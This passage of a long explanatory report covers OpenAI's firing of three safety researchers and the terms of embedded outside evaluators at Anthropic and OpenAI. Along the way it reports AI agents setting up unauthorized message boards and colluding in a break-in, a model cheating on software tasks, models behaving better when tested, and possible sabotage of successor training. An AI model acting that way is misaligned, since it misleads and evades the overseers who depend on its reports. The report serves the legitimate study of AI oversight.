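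On October 8 the three published a letter to the committees and advisers who oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they believed they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent, and OpenAI was still writing the policies for it while it was under way. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, everyone else at the company had to guess what was allowed. They said former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

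The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside auditors and not to use the firings as a pretext for cutting METR's access. It also asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, which partly depends on being able to read a model's written reasoning and spot signs of misbehavior. Finally, it asked OpenAI to say clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

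OpenAI said on October 9 that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and it praised the researchers' "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas." It added that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. In November it announced an agreement with METR, among others, so the worst outcome feared in the letter did not happen.

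Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it doesn't punish people for their views. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI fired any of them for it. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is fairly safe, and it is different from giving an outsider information that the company can't control, which is what this dispute is mostly about.

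### What OpenAI reportedly accused each of them of

OpenAI hasn't published the particular charges, so most of the detail comes from the people it fired.

Korbak says that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and that it did not link the firings to METR. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a company could fire someone for sending METR a restricted document, or for using an unapproved app, and honestly believe that it wasn't firing him for talking to METR.

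Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." He had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, he checked in with his managers, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. That would be a good defense if OpenAI agreed with him about which details were sensitive. For example, a description of a new model may still reveal the idea behind it after the numbers are removed.

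Wang's case is different because OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and she says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive one. If that is the whole story, firing her seems very harsh. There may be more to it, since OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, but it didn't specify which of the three it meant.

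Other accusations circulated as rumors. In September, The Information had published an article about OpenAI's Astra model and fears that it would be harder to monitor. The three deny leaking the story and say it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

On October 22 the *Journal* also reported, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

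Greenblatt was one of the three investigators OpenAI had let into its offices. METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system from July 21 to August 11, so OpenAI's staff had at least two legitimate reasons to be in touch with them. But Greenblatt worked for an outside research group, and a chat with him in September about the design of a new model, for example, would be hard to justify as part of either project. The published accounts don't make clear when the chats took place or what they were about.

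An OpenAI engineer had recently been arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Nothing connects the three researchers to that case, but the arrest would help explain why security staff wanted to look at phones.

### What would settle it

The written rules would be the easiest thing to check. OpenAI says they were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company improvised them. Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information outside approved procedures, but no approved procedure yet for an inquiry like METR's. In that case, Korbak couldn't have done his job without some risk of breaking the rule. OpenAI could publish the policy as it stood in July, with the date of each later change, without revealing anything about its models.

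The messages matter more than the rules, because even if the rules were vague, someone could have sent a document that any reasonable employee would have kept inside the company. Disappearing messages prevent OpenAI from showing exactly what left the company and the researchers from showing that they had cleaned it. People who work on security often use such settings out of habit, so using them isn't proof of bad intent. Greenblatt could say what he received, although he is hardly neutral. The records are probably better in Wang's case, since an email system normally logs who opened a message and when, and the IT department should have her request.

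As with the executive OpenAI fired in January, it would also help to know how the company treats similar breaches by other staff. If a sales manager got only a warning for discussing an unreleased product with a customer on Signal, firing Korbak or Balesni for something comparable would look selective.

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two other researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The main official reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he says he was told that he would only have received a warning if he hadn't also written a memo about the company's security. This known precedent could show either that OpenAI is consistently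 strict about documents that reach outside researchers or that it is strict with people who criticize it. Determining which would require a case from another part of the company.

A legal finding would carry more weight than either side's statements, because a court can order both sides to produce documents and can have witnesses questioned under oath. But it might not settle whether OpenAI fired the three for good reasons. A judge could find only that OpenAI was entitled to fire them, or that whistleblower law doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator.

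### Why an evaluator needs employees to talk

METR's inquiry shows how much an evaluator can depend on employees. For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR asked how OpenAI had built the set and pointed out gaps, and by the third visit it had nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. An evaluator who doesn't know how a company chose the data may not notice what is missing.

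METR also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models involved had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, well before the dates OpenAI had set for the inquiry. Another said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they worked together. METR couldn't investigate that because it was out of scope, but it could tell readers about the possibility. A nervous employee might easily have left out either remark, since neither strictly answered the questions METR had come to investigate.

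Fear does the most damage when few people know about a problem. Suppose that nine employees know about one, and each has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it to the evaluator. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.7^9 \approx 0.96$$

If fear cuts each person's chance of talking to 10 percent, the evaluator still has a 61 percent chance of hearing about it. But if only two people know, fear cuts the evaluator's chance from 51 percent to 19 percent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is valid only if employees decide independently. The two people who know would probably be even more cautious, because the company could easily guess who had talked.

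A guard walked METR's main contact out of the building, and OpenAI didn't say publicly what he had done. As with the January dismissal, this can silence colleagues even if the firing was justified. The evaluator still has a desk, a login and a contract with the company, but can't tell whether a quiet employee has nothing to add or is afraid to speak. No one has measured how much more guarded OpenAI's staff became. The claim that they did comes mainly from the people OpenAI fired, who had a reason to think so.

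However, OpenAI can't let employees tell evaluators whatever they like. It allowed METR to publish only thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and it redacted details of how it had trained one of the models. It can control publication this way only for information that goes through the report. If an engineer describes the same training method to an investigator in a private chat, OpenAI may not know that anyone outside has it, in which case it can't ask the investigator to keep it confidential.

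A written rule could deal with most of this. Before an inquiry starts, the company and the evaluator could list who may speak to whom, on which subjects and through which app, and name someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day. The company would promise not to discipline anyone for what they said in good faith through the approved channel, even if it later decided the information was too sensitive. The channel would have to keep records so that an employee could prove what she had said, and the evaluator should hold them so that her managers couldn't read what she said about them. The promise wouldn't cover someone who copied files or used another channel. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have fired a researcher for sending model designs over Signal, and everyone else would have known they could keep talking to METR.

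## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models shortly before release, which OpenAI has invited them to do since GPT-4. The evaluators give the model tasks and record the results. This can show whether a model is able to write malware, but not whether staff skipped a safety test or ignored alerts from their monitoring software.

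Testing a finished model can also be too late. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use models internally long before the public can. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

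METR encountered the limits of this approach in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measured how long a software task could be, in the time a person would need, before the model failed half the time. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behavior. But it warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them, and that checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

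An embedded evaluator can get some of that access by having its staff work inside the company for a period. They can read training records, question researchers and compare what the company publishes with its internal views.

### The earlier terms

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

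METR had concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, so OpenAI had little reason to use its veto and could easily keep to the informal understanding.

Four companies accepted similar terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose in the public one.

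Evaluators could still be critical under terms like these. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### The pledges and the contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. On September 12 Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

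Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, this promise is weaker than Altman's, because a company could keep it by letting one outside group study one narrow question.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff could use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

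OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. The terms listed for the OpenAI pilots come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

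| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models, starting with how much AI speeds up its research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior |
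| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Systems | About the same as Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Employees | About 15 interviews in the first study | Pre-approved staff; others only after OpenAI knows | The published terms don't mention interviews |
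| Money | No payment; free use of models | Free tools and computing | No payment; free computing, devices and workspace |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because it is unfavorable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Limits the evaluator can disclose | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depend on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and when OpenAI won't confirm what staff said | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions |

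METR has also agreed with OpenAI to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can decide what to look for. The two have preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring system. An earlier test by METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

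The fourth group, Goodfire, is a company that analyzes the internal workings of AI models. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz compares this to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The comparison seems right. The work may be useful, but it is not much of a check on OpenAI.

OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also get the complete, unredacted findings. This is one of the best terms in the agreement because executives can't keep findings about themselves from the people who oversee them, though it helps only if the committee is willing to overrule the executives.

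Gyges points out that Anthropic could remove METR at any time. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire within months, so it doesn't need to remove either evaluator. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalized the details. An evaluator that hopes for the larger contract has a reason to soften its criticism in the first report.

### What METR found at Anthropic

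METR's first study inside Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, so most of it took place before the October announcement. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models might advance faster than outsiders can assess the risks.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

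METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

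The published sentence was defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would probably not have guessed that the company's estimate was so close to two. An outsider couldn't have discovered this by testing the finished model, because it concerns what the company believed.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. METR depends on Anthropic for access, yet it published a finding that Anthropic's leaders might have preferred to avoid.

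### What Anthropic removed

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed secrets that might help its rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's policy on dangerous models, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

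The remaining evidence can't support the conclusion on its own. It is mostly benchmark scores, which have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before in METR's main analysis. Other reasonable choices, such as different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR narrowed this range partly with evidence that readers can't see, and it admitted that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

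Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A rival that learned which methods had sped up Anthropic's training would presumably copy them, which would hurt the company and make AI development harder to slow down. But the same evidence might persuade a regulator that Anthropic itself should slow down. The redactions serve the company's interests in either case, so its explanation is hard to test.

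Anthropic could also show the unredacted report to a government laboratory that sells no AI products, and the laboratory could publish only whether the evidence supported METR's conclusion. Rivals would learn almost nothing, and the public would no longer depend on one organization's judgment.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check could have embarrassed leaders who describe safety as a priority, but dropping it before there were results is also consistent with a practical problem, such as not knowing how to classify work that serves both purposes.

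### What "meta-transparency" can reveal

The public knows about the dropped check and the redactions because METR had the right to disclose them. Apollo calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and made it a condition of its pilot with OpenAI. The evaluator may have to keep some evidence secret, but it can tell readers that it did so and how much this weakened its conclusions.

Suppose an evaluator investigates 100 questions about a company, and the company redacts the answers to 30. Of the 70 published answers, 10 are bad. Readers who don't know about the redactions will think that about 14 percent of the answers are bad. If they are told how many answers were redacted, they can work out that the true figure is between 10 percent, if every hidden answer is good, and 40 percent, if every hidden answer is bad.

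If readers suspect the worst about a redacted passage, a company with favorable information gains by publishing it. The incentive to publish is weaker when the company has a credible innocent reason to redact a lot. At Anthropic, a redacted passage might contain bad news or just a trade secret.

An evaluator can report only the gaps it knows about. Transluce can list the requests that OpenAI refused, but it can't request a document it has never heard of. Describing a gap may also reveal the withheld information, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe for that reason. The evaluator also has to be willing to complain, and METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

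Apollo's right to disclose limits matters most for what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff. It can't publish that information unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since an engineer chatting over lunch may be wrong or may not know what is confidential. But the rule would have made METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in less informative. Under Apollo's terms, METR would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before publishing what researchers told it about the agents' earlier message boards. With meta-transparency, METR could still have reported a refusal, though it might not have been able to explain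 what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the White House accord but not Altman's pledge, which the company didn't mention when it announced the agreements. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI let these groups in voluntarily and he considers them credible.

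The restrictions on talking to staff are probably the most serious. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

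A list of approved employees isn't a bad idea in itself. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, staff have good reason to want to know whom they may talk to, and those on the list now know. But the rule for everyone else defeats much of the purpose, because an engineer who wants to report that her manager hid a failed test would have to tell the company she was talking to Apollo. OpenAI could fix this by having Apollo notify the board's safety committee instead, which could check that the conversation was appropriate without telling her manager.

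OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The companies have good reasons to start small. Every outsider with a login gives spies another way in. Slack contains messages about medical leave, pay disputes and legal advice as well as safety. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an evaluator could accidentally pass one company's secrets to the other, though OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods could reduce this risk. These reasons support screening staff and redacting trade secrets, but they do less to explain why Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models,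 including findings that would reveal nothing about how OpenAI built them.

A short trial is also a sensible way to find problems. But Altman promised a particular level of access, and he could have said in September that OpenAI would begin with less. Anthropic, which faces similar risks from spies and rivals, gave METR broader access a month earlier.

By December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was publicly complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had cut back what it agreed to in November or had always intended something this narrow. The right to talk about limits has already been useful, because a redacted report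 months later would have hidden this dispute.

### What limited access can establish

Apollo plans to test four claims. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, such as sabotaging the training of their successors. One clear transcript could disprove this claim, but confirming it would take records of nearly everything the models did.

Suppose that the models have had a million working sessions inside the company and misbehaved in 20 of them. If Apollo reads 10,000 sessions chosen at random, its chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is

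$$1 - (1 - 0.00002)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.18$$

Even if the evaluator recognized every attempt, it would miss the problem more than four times in five. If it read 100,000 sessions, its chance of finding the problem would rise to about 87 percent. These numbers are invented, and screening software could do better than reading at random. But an evaluator with limited access is much better able to find a problem than to rule one out. OpenAI might wrongly cite a report with no bad findings as proof of safety. Researchers at Nightingale gave a related warning that the pilot may not allow a definitive result.

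Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a company first state its claims about its models' safety, and that the evaluator then try to verify or disprove them. That would make a narrow scope easier to notice, because readers could see which claims the evaluator had been unable to test. But a company could choose claims that are easy to defend, so the evaluator should be able to add its own, such as a claim that executives followed the company's rules when they approved a release.

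Apollo borrows many of its principles from auditing in other industries. It worries that even companies that grant enough access may give evaluators too few resources or ignore their findings. AEF-1, a simpler standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the minimum conditions for evaluators' work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If several evaluators report their terms in the same format, readers can see which company allows the least. But AEF-1 can't force a company to offer better terms, and evaluators who refuse bad terms may lose the work to someone less demanding.

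### Whether the evaluators are independent

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it avoids the most obvious problem with the arrangement in Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. But it gets free access to the companies' models, which Gyges argues is worth too much for METR to call itself independent. The argument is weaker when METR uses the models to analyze the company's data, because the company is then covering the cost of the evaluation. METR's need for the companies' permission to do this work at all is a better reason for concern, and may influence it more than money would.

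Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of them. One member of the team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Disclosure helps readers judge the report, but a ban on job talks during an evaluation and for some time afterward would be safer. It could make evaluators hard to hire, though, since few people understand these models and many who do might want to work at an AI company later.

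The comparison with bank examiners makes METR's position look stronger than it is, as Gyges argues. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can fine it. METR had about 35 employees in September, and its findings have no legal force. Still, the examiners at Wells Fargo had the legal power that METR lacks, and their agency admitted that it had been too slow to act. METR's advantage is that it can publish its findings. Bank examiners mostly report in confidence, so the public may not learn of their findings for years.

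### The cost of findings in writing

The government may still be able to obtain findings that are redacted for the public. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

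The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices. An evaluator who compares a company's public statements with its private estimates, as METR did at Anthropic, produces the kind of evidence that a deception case could use. METR's example is mild, but a lawyer might reasonably worry that the next one would be more serious. The FTC can ask for any unredacted report in the company's files, so a company that fears this is better off preventing evaluators from studying a question than redacting what they find. Nothing public shows that this concern influenced OpenAI's terms.

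The inquiry could also make companies more willing to accept evaluators. The FTC can demand emails and incident logs whether or not an evaluator has read them, so, as in Arlen's model, a company has less reason to avoid looking. An evaluator's report would still save the FTC's lawyers a lot of searching, much as Truleo's software points supervisors to the right minute of video. The risk to a company of letting evaluators in therefore depends on how thoroughly the FTC would have searched without their help.
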